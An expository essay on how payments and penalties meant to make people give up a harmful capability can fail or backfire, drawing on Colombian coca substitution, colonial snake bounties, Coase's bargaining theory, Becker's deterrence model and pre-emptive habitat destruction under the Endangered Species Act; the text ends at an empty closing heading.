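# Paying or penalising actors to give up a harmful capability, and how such schemes backfire

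## What it means to pay or penalise someone to stop

In May 2014, during peace talks, the Colombian government and the FARC guerrillas announced that farmers who grew coca, the raw material of cocaine, would receive material help to replace it with legal crops once the two sides signed a final agreement. The area under coca grew from 48,000 hectares in 2013 to 171,000 in 2017. *The Rise and Persistence of Illegal Crops* (Mejía, Prem and Vargas, 2019) traces the surge to the announcement itself.

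Governments have paid farmers to uproot drug crops, bought guns from their owners, offered bounties on pests and punished people who carried on regardless. In each case the sponsor wants someone to give up a *harmful capability*, which here is any means of causing harm, such as a coca field, a gun, a weapons stockpile or an AI model with dangerous skills. A *dangerous AI capability* is an AI skill that could cause severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks autonomously.

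### The parts of a scheme

Who holds the capability determines whom the sponsor can pay or threaten. A coca field has a grower and a gun has an owner, so the sponsor can make an offer or a threat to that person. A wild cobra has no holder, so when officials in British India wanted fewer cobras, they could only pay whoever brought one in.

The sponsor then has to count something, often a stand-in for what it cares about. From 2007 Fort Benning, a United States Army post in Georgia, paid hunters $40 for each wild pig's tail. The Army wanted fewer pigs on the post, but a nearby meat processor told the radio programme Freakonomics that callers had asked him to save tails for them.

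Schemes also differ in who does the counting. Colombia's coca figures come from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, which neither grows coca nor collects the payments. Local officials may be less independent. In some early wildlife bounty schemes in British India, they falsified records or paid inflated claims, according to *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, an archive study by the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue group.

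How many people respond depends on the size of the payment or penalty. The British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012) draws on official papers to describe a trial of cobra rewards that Dr Edward Nicholson ran at Bangalore in 1873. When he paid eight annas a cobra (an anna was a sixteenth of a rupee), villagers brought him as many as 20 snakes at a time. When he cut the rate to three annas, he received far fewer snakes.

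Finally, the effects may not last. After being paid to stop, a farmer can replant and a gun owner can buy another gun. Fort Benning's pig bounty ended after three years, at a cost of about $125,000, and a reporter who later toured the post at dusk saw at least fifteen pigs come out to feed.

Schemes also differ in what the money buys. A payment for a flow buys restraint over a period. For example, a farmer receives a sum for each hectare he does not plant this year, and next year the sponsor must pay again or hope that he has found a better alternative. *Crop substitution* tries to provide that alternative by paying or helping growers to replace a drug crop with a legal one. *Compensated eradication* pays a grower for each unit of land on which a drug crop is destroyed. This removes the standing crop, but the grower keeps the field and can replant it the next year.

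A payment for a stock buys things that already exist. The usual form is a *buy-back*, a public purchase of harmful items from their holders so that the authorities can destroy or convert them. The sponsor pays only once for a gun that is melted down, but the seller might never have used it, or may spend the money on a replacement.

A *bounty* is a reward for each harmful item that someone destroys, or for each violation or violator that they report. Recipients need not have the capability themselves. The sponsor gets help from many people, but their income then depends on the supply of harmful items or offenders.

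Penalties take money, liberty or the crop itself from a holder who carries on. Colombian aircraft, for example, sprayed coca with the herbicide glyphosate. Penalties have an advantage over payments because they do not encourage anyone to take up the activity. But they give holders a reason to hide, move or bribe inspectors, and a penalty that officials cannot enforce may change very little. Many governments, including Colombia's, have used payments and penalties together.

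### Baselines and the responses to them

Suppose the growers in one valley planted 100 hectares of coca last year, and the government offers them a sum for every hectare they cut from that total. The 100 hectares are the *baseline*, the level of activity from which the government measures a reduction. If the growers plant 70 hectares this year, the government pays them for 30.

Now suppose that the price of coca leaf had fallen, and that the growers would have planted only 80 hectares even without the payment. The government has paid for a reduction of 30 hectares but caused a reduction of only 10. The other 20 hectares lack *additionality*. A reduction is additional if it would not have happened without the payment or penalty.

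Growers who hear of the offer a year early can gain even more. They can plant 130 hectares, wait for the government to take that as its baseline, then cut back to 100 and be paid for giving up 30. This is an *anticipation effect*, a change in behaviour before a scheme starts because people expect it. The Colombian surge after the press release is an example on a national scale.

An *entry effect* occurs when new actors take up the harmful activity, or existing ones expand it, in order to be paid to stop. For example, a man who has never kept snakes might start breeding cobras for the reward. The two effects can coincide, as when a farmer plants his first coca because of a rumoured payment, but entry can also continue for as long as the payments do.

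*Displacement* is the movement of a suppressed activity to another place, actor or method. Mejía and colleagues cite earlier research on Colombian growers who moved their coca to areas where spraying was less likely. A count inside the valley can therefore be accurate and still miss what the growers have planted over the ridge.

*Selective enforcement* means applying a rule to some violators and not others because of bribes, politics or how easy they are to reach. For example, police might uproot a smallholder's coca but leave alone the landowner who pays them. This selectivity can't be detected from the total number of hectares they uproot.

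### Failure and perverse effect

A scheme fails when it leaves the harm roughly where it would have been anyway. It has a perverse effect when the harm ends up greater than it would have been without the scheme. Put as a subtraction:

effect of the scheme = harm with the scheme − harm without the scheme

A result near zero means the scheme failed, and a result above zero means it had a perverse effect. Nobody can observe the last term, so it must be estimated from a place or period that the scheme did not affect.

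In the valley where growers planted 130 hectares and then cut back to 100, the government recorded a reduction of 30. But the growers would have planted only 80 without the scheme, so the government paid for an extra 20 hectares of coca. A scheme can also work when coca spreads. If coca would have spread from 100 hectares to 150 without a scheme but spreads only to 120 with it, the scheme has prevented 30 hectares of planting.

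Before-and-after counts alone therefore reveal little about a scheme's effect. In the Madras Presidency, a province of British India, recorded snakebite deaths rose from 1,033 in 1871/72 to 2,094 in 1872/73, according to the British Library. Madras had introduced a reward for dead snakes in 1872, and by March 1873 it was counting 425,057 of them in a month. The reward could have increased deaths, but better reporting or an unusually bad year for snakebites would produce the same figures. Sir Joseph Fayrer, the leading medical authority on snakebite at the India Office, described the returns of the period as "very imperfect".

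Fort Benning is harder to judge. Robert Holtfreter, a doctoral researcher at Auburn University whom the Army had asked to monitor the bounty, estimated that the post had perhaps 1,000 pigs at the start. A year and a half later, hunters had claimed bounties on more pigs than that, yet his tracking and trapping data showed the population growing. A drought was ending at the time, which would have meant more food for pigs with or without a bounty. The Army had also begun to give hunters cafeteria waste as bait, and surviving pigs ate it. Because the bait was part of the scheme, its effect has to be separated from that of the rain, which would take pig counts from similar country that had the rain but no bounty. The presenter of Freakonomics conceded that the evidence was "a bit murky".

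Penalties have to meet the same test. Mexico City banned cars from the road on certain days based on their number plates. According to the same programme, many residents bought a second car, often an older and less efficient one, and total driving rose. The ban seems to have backfired, but the rise alone does not prove it, because driving might have been growing already.

Mejía and colleagues came closer to the evidence needed for such a claim. They compared Colombian municipalities well suited to growing coca with less suited ones, and checked that cultivation in the two groups had followed parallel trends before the negotiators' announcement. Cultivation in the less suited municipalities therefore gives some idea of what would have happened in the others without the announcement.

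### The cobra story as a test of evidence

The cobra effect, the most famous perverse effect, has much weaker support. The German economist Horst Siebert named his 2001 book on economic policy mistakes, *Der Kobra-Effekt*, after a story about colonial Delhi. In the story, the British offer a reward for dead cobras, and residents start to breed them. When the government finds out and cancels the reward, the breeders release their now worthless snakes, leaving Delhi with more cobras than it had at the beginning. Vikas Mehrotra, a professor of finance, told a typical version to Freakonomics in 2012. He gave no date and did not name the official responsible, but said the release worsened the menace "by a few orders of magnitude".

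The Delhi cobra story counts as a perverse effect only if the British offered a reward for cobras and people bred a number of them to claim it, then released them. The city must also have ended up with more cobras than it would have had without the reward.

The reward is plausible, because a table of rates that Fayrer published in 1878 lists two annas a snake for the Punjab, the province that then included Delhi.

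The evidence about cobra breeding consists of rumours, predictions and experts' doubts. The Friends of Snakes Society found the allegation in a British newspaper of September 1873, which reported that Madras had halved its reward and restricted it to cobras. The correspondent wrote that "it was alleged" that some people bred cobras to collect the money. He did not seem persuaded, since so much of the province was snake-infested scrub that there was hardly any limit to the number a person could catch. Another newspaper insinuated in 1876 that nine-tenths of the cobras killed in Bengal had come from back yards. By 1877 the idea had reached officials. The government of Bombay declined to raise its rewards because that would "put a premium on breeding" snakes, but it cited no case of anyone breeding them.

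Ten years later the same government asked the Bombay Natural History Society whether the rumours were true. The society's honorary secretary, Phipson (1887), in *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward*, called the practice "highly improbable". To the best of his knowledge, the cobra had never bred in confinement. He suspected that the rumours arose because forest people collected snakes' eggs, kept them until they hatched, and claimed the reward if the young were venomous. He thought officials should encourage this. It is very different from farming cobras, though additionality may have been poor, because some of the hatchlings the government paid for would presumably have died in the wild anyway.

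Phipson gave his opinion by letter and did not base it on a field inquiry. The society's journal printed his reply with a note that district officers often mentioned such rumours and that it would be good to establish the truth soon. Fayrer dismissed the breeding theory in 1891, arguing that venomous snakes take too long to reach full size for anyone to profit. But Phipson had described people collecting the reward on newly hatched snakes, which weakens Fayrer's argument.

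The rumour persisted despite both men's doubts. In Hansard (1907), the record of the British Parliament, a member named Rees asserts that the rewards encouraged professional snake charmers to breed poisonous snakes. The Secretary of State for India, John Morley, neither confirmed nor denied this, but replied that local governments across India together did not usually spend more than £200 a year on such rewards. That sum would not have supported much of a breeding industry by then.

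The evidence on breeding comes mostly from Madras, Bombay and Bengal, not from Delhi. The Friends of Snakes Society found no contemporary documentation of a breeding operation anywhere and no record of a prosecution. *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (Le Breton, 2024) also reports little evidence for the Delhi story. The Society says the episode "almost certainly never happened", but its evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. A search of newspapers and government files can miss a good deal, and the Society is a conservation group with its own view about killing snakes. It would be fairer to call the breeding unsupported, and unlikely on any large scale. There is even less evidence for the mass release, which appears in none of the rumours the Society quotes.

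Nicholson's report from Bangalore is better evidence. He predicted that a reward would fail. A low one would make no perceptible difference to the number of cobras. A high one would lead people to look for cobras in distant places and keep them alive until they could sell them, at unlimited expense to the government, while cobras around the town remained "nearly as plentiful as ever". He expected waste and dishonesty, but not an increase in the number of cobras. Michael Vann, a historian who studied the French colonial files on a rat bounty in Hanoi, prefers the term "rat effect".

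### Three positions

Supporters of payment argue that people give up a harmful capability most readily when doing so won't ruin them, and that buying them out can cost less than fighting them. Supporters of penalties argue that payment rewards the people who caused the problem and tempts others to join them, while a credible threat of loss deters people without creating that temptation. Others think neither approach works while the activity stays profitable, because someone else can take over the customers of anyone who stops.

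## The case for paying

Supporters of payment argue that a harmful activity is easier to ban than to stop. A ministry can outlaw coca quickly, but someone then has to go to every field, get past whoever guards it, and return when the grower replants. *Deeply Rooted* (2021), a study of rural Colombia by the conflict-prevention organisation Crisis Group, reports replanting rates of 40 to 50 per cent or more after forced eradication. It also describes casualties among soldiers pulling up plants, and growers who sided with armed groups because the state had come only to destroy their income. Where the police cannot stay, a voluntary agreement with growers may be the only control available.

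Crisis Group recommends crop substitution, drawing much of its evidence from interviews with growers, who had an obvious interest in the answer. But the advantages of coca they described are specific. Coca can first be harvested six or seven months after planting and then every three months, while pineapple takes sixteen months and rubber nine years. Buyers collect coca from the farm, which matters where transport to market can cost more than the load is worth. The price stays above the cost of production, so shopkeepers will lend against the crop to people who have no bank account or land title. Growers who stop lose these advantages, and supporters of payment regard the money as compensation for that loss, regardless of whether the crop is legal.

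An offer of money also encourages people to identify themselves. Officials told Crisis Group that they had no robust data on whether small farms or large plantations grew most of Colombia's coca. *Good incentives, bad timing* (Mejía, Prem and Vargas, 2019) reports that more than 100,000 families had enrolled in the country's substitution programme by mid-2019. Police searching for hidden fields would have struggled to compile a list of these families, although a grower who enrols one plot may not disclose another.

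### Coase's bargain

The theory behind buying people out comes from the economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which describes a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's crops. Two steers destroy $3 worth of crops a year, and three destroy $6 worth. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, a third steer costs him an extra $3. If the law doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep only two, and he forgoes that money by keeping the third. Either way the third steer costs him $3 and he keeps it only if it is worth more than that, so the law changes who pays whom without changing the size of the herd.

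A grower who is offered 300 to leave a field bare and plants it anyway gives up 300, just as if a court had fined him that amount. A deal is possible whenever stopping the harm is worth more to the sponsor than the field earns its owner. Coase's farmer clears $2 on a piece of land where the rancher must pay $3 for trampled crops, so both men are better off if the rancher pays him between $2 and $3 to leave it uncultivated.

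A sponsor may have to pay more than it expects. Medema and Zerbe (1998), in *The Coase Theorem*, review surveys in which people asked for two to nineteen times as much to give up an environmental good as they would pay to get it. A farmer or gun owner may likewise want far more than the market value of what he holds.

Under the Coase theorem, as Medema (2020) states it in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, people will use resources efficiently no matter who held the rights at the start, if they are rational and transacting costs nothing. Coase himself called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". Somebody has to find the other party, negotiate, draw up a contract and inspect the result. In practice, such a bargain needs clear rights, few parties and enforceable promises.

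A coca grower has no legal right to his crop. But Medema and Zerbe cite the economist Douglas Allen's definition of an economic right as the ability to exercise a choice without penalty. A grower whom the police can't reach has that ability, so the government can pay him not to grow coca. But his neighbour and anyone else who can clear a patch of forest have the same ability.

The number of people to be paid is a further difficulty, since an estimated 215,000 Colombian families were growing coca in 2016. Laboratory evidence suggests, however, that large groups can sometimes still bargain successfully. In the 1980s, Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer ran bargaining games in which one player had the right to choose the outcome. He could, for example, take $5 and leave the other player nothing, or choose $4 each, for a larger total. Medema and Zerbe report that players reached the efficient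 outcome in 92 per cent of over 500 games, and that groups of 10 and 20 did so 98 per cent of the time. But these players were students with a few dollars at stake, the experimenters had settled who held the right, and no outsider could join and demand a share.

A contract is even harder to enforce when it covers a crime. Some Colombian coca growers doubted that the government would pay them. The FARC, which had long regulated the coca trade, promised to make sure the government did, but it was about to disarm. The American purchase of uranium from Soviet weapons was much closer to Coase's example of two neighbours, because there was one government on each side.

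### When planting pays

The main objection to payment is the entry effect. Suppose a plot costs c to plant. It yields revenue r if the grower harvests it, and earns s if he surrenders it to the scheme, which happens with probability q. Planting is worthwhile when

qs + (1 − q)r > c

Take a poor plot with c = 200, r = 150 and s = 350. Without a scheme, the grower would spend 200 to earn 150, a loss of 50, so he leaves the land alone. If he has an even chance of payment, he can expect 0.5 × 350 + 0.5 × 150 = 250, and planting brings him an average profit of 50. He breaks even when

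q = (c − r) / (s − r) = 50 / 200 = 0.25

If he believes that his chance of payment is better than one in four, the scheme gives him a reason to plant coca on land where he otherwise wouldn't have. The same reasoning applies to a crop that he can harvest for years, except that r has to include everything the plot would earn over that time.

If the sponsor lowers s below 200, nobody would plant this plot for the money. But a grower on better land, whose harvest is worth 300, won't give it up for 200. An offer of 350 would persuade him, and it would also make the poor plot worth planting. Lowering a uniform payment therefore reduces entry, but it also leads the most productive growers to refuse the offer.

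Coase described a version of this problem in which a strip of land would cost $11 to farm and yield a crop worth $10, so normally nobody would farm it. If the rancher next door must pay for whatever his cattle trample, the farmer can plant the strip and collect $10 for the ruined crop. The farmer loses $1 a year and the rancher loses $10, so the rancher has a strong reason to pay him to stop. Coase expected such planting to be brief, because both men would gain from an agreement to end it. However, his rancher has to deal with only one farmer and one strip, while a government that settles with one grower still has to deal with everyone else who has unplanted land.

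### Fixing the baseline

Supporters of payment reply that the government should choose a cut-off date earlier than the announcement and pay only for plots that its records show were growing coca on that date. A plot planted later can earn the payment s only if an official mistakes it for an older one or takes a bribe to list it. If the probability of this, q, is 0.1, the grower can expect 0.1 × 350 + 0.9 × 150 = 170, which is less than the 200 it costs to plant, so he has no reason to plant. Better records bring q closer to zero.

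In this example the scheme can tolerate errors on up to a quarter of new plots. Higher payments require more accurate records. If s were 1,150, the break-even probability would fall to 50 / 1,000, or 5 per cent.

If the cut-off date for eligibility fell after the announcement, farmers would have time to plant coca to qualify. Colombia's negotiators signalled in 2014 that help would go to poor areas that already had coca, as Mejía and colleagues note, but the programme did not take shape until late 2016.

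The economist Clifford Holderness's distinction between open and closed classes, which Medema and Zerbe explain, shows why a closed list works. Anyone can enter an open class for free, but a newcomer can join a closed class only by buying a place from a member. A register with a fixed date turns coca growers from an open class into a closed one. The right to payment raises the price of each listed plot, so a buyer gains nothing by entering. Existing owners receive a windfall, but nobody can claim one by clearing new ground.

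All this depends on having the register. In Colombia, inspectors can rarely check coca on the ground, the official figures rely on satellite data, and many areas have no up-to-date land registry. Bolivia did build a register, but for a scheme that lets farmers keep a limited plot of coca instead of paying them to give it up. Open Society Foundations' *Habeas Coca* (2015) describes how the government logs each plot in a database and cross-checks it, while the local growers' union enforces the limit. The foundations present the policy as a model for other countries, so their account is sympathetic. Grisaffi and Ledebur's *Citizenship or Repression?* also credits Bolivia's community-based approach with a substantial fall in coca.

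Even where records are good, growers may expect the next government to offer another scheme in five years with a later cut-off. In that case, q becomes their estimate of the chance that the new scheme will cover what they plant today. A fixed baseline also rewards the people who broke the law first and gives nothing to neighbours who held off. Crisis Group recommends better roads, access to credit and formal land titles, which would avoid this unfairness if the government extended them to farmers who never grew coca.

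### Threats made for money

Threatening to plant a field may cost nothing, even though planting it costs money. Medema (2016) traces the extortion objection to the economist Stanislaw Wellisz, who suggested in 1964 that Coase's approach would let people collect bribes by threatening to start harmful businesses. In 1971 G. A. Mumey extended the objection to existing polluters, who could get a larger payment by threatening to pollute more. Donald Shoup argued the same year that potential newcomers could make threats too.

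Coase's original article partly answered this. He accepted that a rancher might enlarge his herd to extract more money, but considered such manoeuvres "preliminaries to an agreement" that would not change the herd's eventual size. Jeffrey Jaffe replied to Mumey in 1975 that a polluter would not waste resources on a threat he did not mean to carry out, since simply being able to pollute more would get him a better offer. If Jaffe was right, the sponsor overpays but the harm does not grow. However, Donald Regan had already pointed out that people must occasionally carry out their threats for others to believe them.

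Harold Demsetz argued that competition among extortionists would drive the price of extortion to zero. That could help a sponsor who needs only some of them to stop and can choose the cheapest. But a government that wants to rid a valley of coca cannot make the growers compete on price, because it needs an agreement with every grower.

Medema (2014) shows in *A magnificent business prospect* that the dispute lasted so long partly because the two sides made different assumptions. In his later survey, he explains that entry and extortion both disappear if zero transaction costs imply complete property rights. Critics call the theorem a tautology when it is defended this way, and the defence is little help to a government that faces open entry.

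A fixed baseline deals with part of Mumey's objection. A grower registered with one hectare of coca cannot collect for three by planting two more, but he can still threaten to plant them unless the government makes a new deal. If the government cannot punish him, its only defence is to refuse, and he will believe the refusal only if he thinks it would tolerate the extra coca. An AI developer could put a sponsor in the same position by hinting at a dangerous project in the hope of a reward for dropping it.

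### Paying for the same field twice

Growers can replant once they have the money, so supporters of payment propose instalments that each depend on an inspection.

Suppose coca would earn a grower 100 a season more than his best legal alternative, and the sponsor pays him 150 for each season in which inspectors find no coca. If inspectors detect replanting with probability d, a grower who replants gains 100 but can expect to lose 150d, so he does better by not replanting when d is above two thirds. An unconditional lump sum paid upfront, however large, would not give him this incentive.

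Colombia's substitution programme used a version of this design. According to Crisis Group, it offered families who uprooted their coca monthly food subsidies for a year, worth a total of $3,400. They would then receive $500 for subsistence crops and livestock, $2,560 for a new livelihood plus $900 of technical assistance, and up to $2,900 in longer-term investment. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime handled verification. The full package came to $10,260, of which food subsidies made up about a third.

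Instalments deter a coca grower from replanting only until the last one arrives. If his legal income doesn't match what coca would earn him by then, replanting will pay again. Rubber trees planted on the day he uprooted his coca would still be eight years from their first yield when the food subsidy ended.

Staging also moves risk onto the grower, who destroys his crop first and then waits for the money. *Alternative Development in Bolivia* (2004), a memo by the advocacy groups Andean Information Network and WOLA, reports that Bolivian growers could receive American aid only after eradication, and that the aid was generally slow to arrive and insufficient. In Colombia's peace talks, farmers asked for a gradual reduction, but the government wanted the coca removed immediately and prevailed. A gradual schedule could have exchanged a quarter of the plants for a quarter of the money, so that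 neither side had to trust the other with everything at once. However, growers could have kept selling leaf from the remaining plants.

Paying whole communities is another way to get people to keep their promises. The sponsor negotiates one contract instead of dozens, and neighbours can see a new coca field long before an inspector arrives. Suppose that 50 households share a yearly payment worth 200 to each, and lose all of it if inspectors find coca on any farm. Each household could then lose 200 if a neighbour replants, which gives it a reason to discourage replanting. But if each has an independent 2 per cent chance of replanting during the year, the probability that none does is only 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, and a single household that replants could lose the other 49 their payment.

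The sponsor can soften the rule by cutting the total payment in proportion to the number of farms with coca. One offender would then cost each household 4 instead of 200, which is fairer but gives the neighbours much less reason to intervene. If the offender sells to an armed group, they may not dare to intervene under either rule.

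## The case for penalising

A government that pays coca growers to stop uses money from taxpayers who never grew coca. Supporters of penalties would rather charge the growers. Baumol and Oates (1988), in *Taxes versus subsidies*, liken polluters who want public help with cleanup to a robber who asks his victims to pay him to give up crime. They accept that some polluters have a better claim, such as a firm that built its factory far from any town before one grew up around it. Still, they see a presumption against rewarding people for the damage they have done.

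Penalties need no budget for buying people out, although they need inspectors and courts. They also don't attract newcomers, since a fine, unlike a payment to stop, gives nobody a reason to plant land that wouldn't otherwise be worth planting. Governments have used penalties against drug crops, including Colombia's aerial spraying and the Taliban's bans on opium poppy, and legislators have written fines into AI laws.

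### Becker's model of deterrence

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats offenders as people who choose between occupations like anyone else. A person commits an offence if he expects to do better from it than from spending his time on something else. Let g be what he gains over his best legal alternative, p the probability that the authorities detect and convict him, and f the penalty. He stops when

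pf > g

If a farmer gains 15 more from coca than from legal work and the fine is 100, any probability of being fined above 15 per cent will deter him. Better-paid legal work, like a heavier fine, lowers the probability needed. If he could earn 10 more from pineapples, his gain from coca would fall to 5, and a probability just above 5 per cent would be enough. Penalties and crop substitution can therefore reinforce each other.

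This simple product of p and f applies to someone indifferent to risk. In Becker's model, a person who enjoys risk responds more to a rise in the probability of conviction than to an equal percentage rise in the penalty, while a cautious person responds more to the penalty. Becker cites two studies of seven serious crimes across American states, which found fewer offences where conviction was more likely and punishment heavier. The probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. This evidence for deterrence is weaker than it looks, because a wave of crime could produce the same pattern by overwhelming the courts and lowering the conviction rate.

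Becker also asked how much enforcement is worth buying. He added up three costs to society:

L = D + C + bpfO

D is the net damage from offences, C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the last term is the cost of punishing them. O is the number of offences. The factor b depends on the type of punishment. It is close to zero for a fine, which moves money from one person to another. For prison it is greater than one, because the prisoner loses his freedom and taxpayers also pay for the guards.

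The cheapest way to deter people who are indifferent to risk is to inspect rarely and fine heavily, because inspectors cost money and fines cost society almost nothing. A 1 per cent chance of a fine of 2,000 has the same expected cost as a 20 per cent chance of a fine of 100. But Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. A heavy fine is also a weaker deterrent to people who can't pay it, such as someone who owns 300 and faces a fine of 2,000.

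### Subsidies and charges

As with Coase's rancher, a payment for stopping and a charge for continuing can give the same incentive to someone already in the business. Suppose a factory earns π(x) when it emits x tonnes of smoke. With a charge of t per tonne, it is left with

π(x) − tx

If the government instead pays t for each tonne below a baseline B, the factory is left with

π(x) + t(B − x) = π(x) − tx + tB

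Either way, emitting another tonne costs the owner t. The two expressions differ only by tB, which does not depend on x. This difference therefore does not affect how much smoke he chooses to emit, but it can determine whether the factory is worth running.

Suppose a factory breaks even while emitting 10 tonnes, and t is 5. The owner cuts emissions to 8 tonnes, which costs him 5 in lost profit. Under the charge he also pays 40 on the remaining 8 tonnes, so he loses 45 and may close. Under the subsidy he receives 10 and ends up 5 ahead, so other people will want to open factories. Ten such factories originally emitted 100 tonnes. If five more open and qualify for the same payment, the fifteen will emit 120 tonnes, even though each emits less than the original ten did.

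In *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions*, Kohn credits Baumol and Oates with first recognising this effect and explains it with the simplest case, in which smoke is proportional to output. Each firm cuts its output to collect the subsidy and makes a profit, which attracts new firms until competition eliminates it. By then the price must be lower than before the scheme, because at a higher price some firms could refuse the subsidy, expand and make money. Customers buy more at the lower price, so total output and pollution both rise.

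A subsidy does not always raise pollution. Kohn describes simulations by the economist Stuart Mestelman in which pollution fell, either because smaller firms polluted less per unit of output or because new firms drove up the cost of scarce managers. Cleaner equipment can also reduce pollution. Fullerton and Mohr propose combining the subsidy with a tax on output, which stops production from expanding. In their computational model, the combination raised welfare more than three times as much as the subsidy alone.

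Existing firms may also respond differently to bribes and charges before a scheme starts. In *Asymmetry between Bribes and Charges* (1966), the economists Morton Kamien, Nancy Schwartz and F. Trenery Dolbear argued that a firm expecting a bribe could pollute more to raise its baseline, which a firm expecting a charge has no reason to do. Plott and Mestelman (1968), in *A Note on the Symmetry between Bribes and Charges*, replied with a model in which the bribe gives the best result and the charge does not. They concluded that neither policy is better in general, because such results depend on the details of each model.

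Supporters of payment favour a closed register, which would remove much of the difference. A newcomer would have no baseline and couldn't collect anything. But he also wouldn't have to pay for his pollution, whereas under a charge he would, so he will still enter if the business is profitable without the subsidy.

### When hiding is cheap

In Becker's condition, the authorities choose p by hiring more or fewer police, but offenders can change it too. Suppose again that an actor gains 15 from a harmful activity and faces a fine of 100. If inspectors would detect him 20 per cent of the time, he expects to pay 20, so he stops.

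Now suppose he can spend 5 on hiding the activity, which cuts the detection rate to 5 per cent. His expected fine is 5, so carrying on in secret costs him 10 in total. He is 5 better off than if he stopped, so he carries on. Officials see one fewer offender, but the harm is unchanged.

Raising the fine to 300 would make hiding this way cost him 5 + 15 = 20, which is more than he gains. But a higher fine also gives him reason to hide more carefully. If he can cut the detection rate to 1 per cent by spending 10, secrecy will cost him 10 + 3 = 13 and he will carry on. The fine would have to exceed 500 to stop him. Malik (1990) shows in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one, because offenders spend resources on avoiding detection.

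Surprise inspections make hiding harder, since a firm that knows the date can prepare for it. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* finds that the maximum fine is best when inspections are a surprise, but a lower fine may be best when the regulator announces them.

### Early destruction under the Endangered Species Act

A person who expects a ban can also do the harmful thing before the ban applies. The best-studied example concerns the red-cockaded woodpecker, a bird of the American South that nests in old pines. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 bars landowners from damaging the habitat of a listed species that lives on their land, but they can legally cut the trees that would attract the woodpeckers before any arrive.

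Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, model his choice. He does better to cut early when

chance of restriction × loss if restricted > cost of cutting early

Estimates from the mid-1990s of the timber income an owner would forgo for a single colony ranged from $30,000 to $200,000. If he stood to lose $100,000 and cutting early would cost him $5,000, he would cut as soon as he thought the chance of restriction was above 5 per cent. The chance of restriction is the chance that woodpeckers arrive multiplied by the chance that officials find them. Better detection raises that chance and, because cutting early is legal, leads to more destruction, the opposite of its effect in Becker's model.

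To test this, Lueck and Michael used government surveys of 1,199 privately owned forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. They counted the woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot, since the birds can travel up to 15 miles to find a new home. They compared plots with many colonies nearby to plots with few, allowing for the age and species of the trees, the quality of the site, the type of owner and, in some versions, the value of the timber.

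A 50-year-old stand of trees with no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles had an estimated 44.1 per cent chance of being felled during the period. With 171 colonies nearby, the average for the five counties with the most woodpeckers, the chance was 50.9 per cent. Owners in areas with many woodpeckers also cut their trees at an age 2.5 to 3.3 years younger than owners in areas with few. Lueck and Michael suspect that a small number of owners made large changes. One such owner, Ben Cone, cut his timber at 40 years instead of 80 to keep more woodpeckers from settling.

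They estimate that owners felled between 5,090 and 15,144 extra acres in total, at most 1.6 per cent of the region's suitable private pine forest. Under ideal conditions, that land could have housed 25 to 76 colonies.

The results for colonies within 10 and 15 miles were statistically significant, but those within 5 miles were not. Lueck and Michael suggest that some of the closest plots were already restricted, so their owners could not cut. The study also used one average timber price for the whole region and had no data on each plot's distance from a mill. If the areas with the most woodpeckers were closer to mills, owners there might have cut more for reasons unrelated to the birds.

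The findings do not show that the Act left woodpeckers with less habitat overall. The Act also stopped owners who already had colonies from felling their trees, and Lueck and Michael could not estimate how much forest that saved. *Anti-Conservation Incentives*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts four studies, including theirs, in which the Act led landowners to act in ways that harmed habitat. But it leaves open whether the Act does more harm than good.

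The woodpecker had been a protected species since 1970, so these owners were trying to keep an existing rule from reaching their land. Lueck and Michael also mention that after North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners developed 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount of wetland within a few months in 1999. This figure comes from a newspaper report, but the timing makes it likely that the landowners were rushing to act before the rules changed.

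### How supporters of penalties reply

Leniency for people who disclose an offence is one remedy for concealment, and it works best when several people share the secret. Suppose the actor who spends 5 on hiding needs an accountant's help, and leniency creates a 10 per cent chance that the accountant will report him. The overall chance of detection rises from 5 per cent to 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 14.5 per cent. Carrying on now costs him 19.5, made up of the 5 he spends on hiding and an expected penalty of 14.5. He stops because this is more than the 15 he gains.

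Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) apply this idea to price-fixing cartels, in which a firm can betray its partners by charging less or by reporting them in return for leniency. Lambsdorff, in *Deterrence and Constrained Enforcement*, suggests supporting high penalties for bribery with leniency for those who report their own offence. An alternative he describes is to punish an official only mildly for taking a bribe in advance. The official could then keep the money and do nothing in return, so people would be less willing to pay him.

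Leniency is less effective against someone who works alone. If the actor has no accountant, confessing would save him the 10 that secrecy costs, but he would have to give up a gain of 15. Leniency can even weaken deterrence if he can wait until inspectors arrive and then confess. The government can prevent this by offering leniency only to people who confess before an investigation begins.

Another remedy is to punish concealment more heavily than the offence itself. Suppose the fine stays at 100 for an open offence but rises to 1,200 for a hidden one. An open offence still costs the actor an expected 20, while a carefully hidden one costs 22, made up of 10 for the hiding and an expected fine of 12. If he gains 15 from the offence, he stops. If he gains 30, he carries on openly, where officials can see what he is doing and try another approach. A fine of 1,200 for all offences would have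 led him to hide the activity, since an open offence would then cost him an expected 240. However, officials would have to prove concealment, and a court may be reluctant to convict when the penalty is twelve times that for an open offence.

A government can prevent a rush before a ban by applying the rule from the day it announces it, or by freezing new activity while it consults on the details. North Carolina's landowners would have had little time to dig ditches if the wetland rules had taken effect at once. But a government that acts without warning gives up the chance to learn from the people affected, and legislatures usually have to debate a law in public before they pass it.

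Short notice would not have helped the woodpeckers, because the law was already in force. In 1995 the United States Fish and Wildlife Service began offering landowners an agreement called Safe Harbor. An owner agrees to protect the number of woodpeckers he has at the start, and the Service promises not to restrict his land further if more arrive. The starting number becomes the baseline for penalties, so he no longer needs to fear attracting more birds. Lueck and Michael expected such policies to reduce early cutting but not to eliminate the incentive for it.

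## The case that neither works while the activity pays

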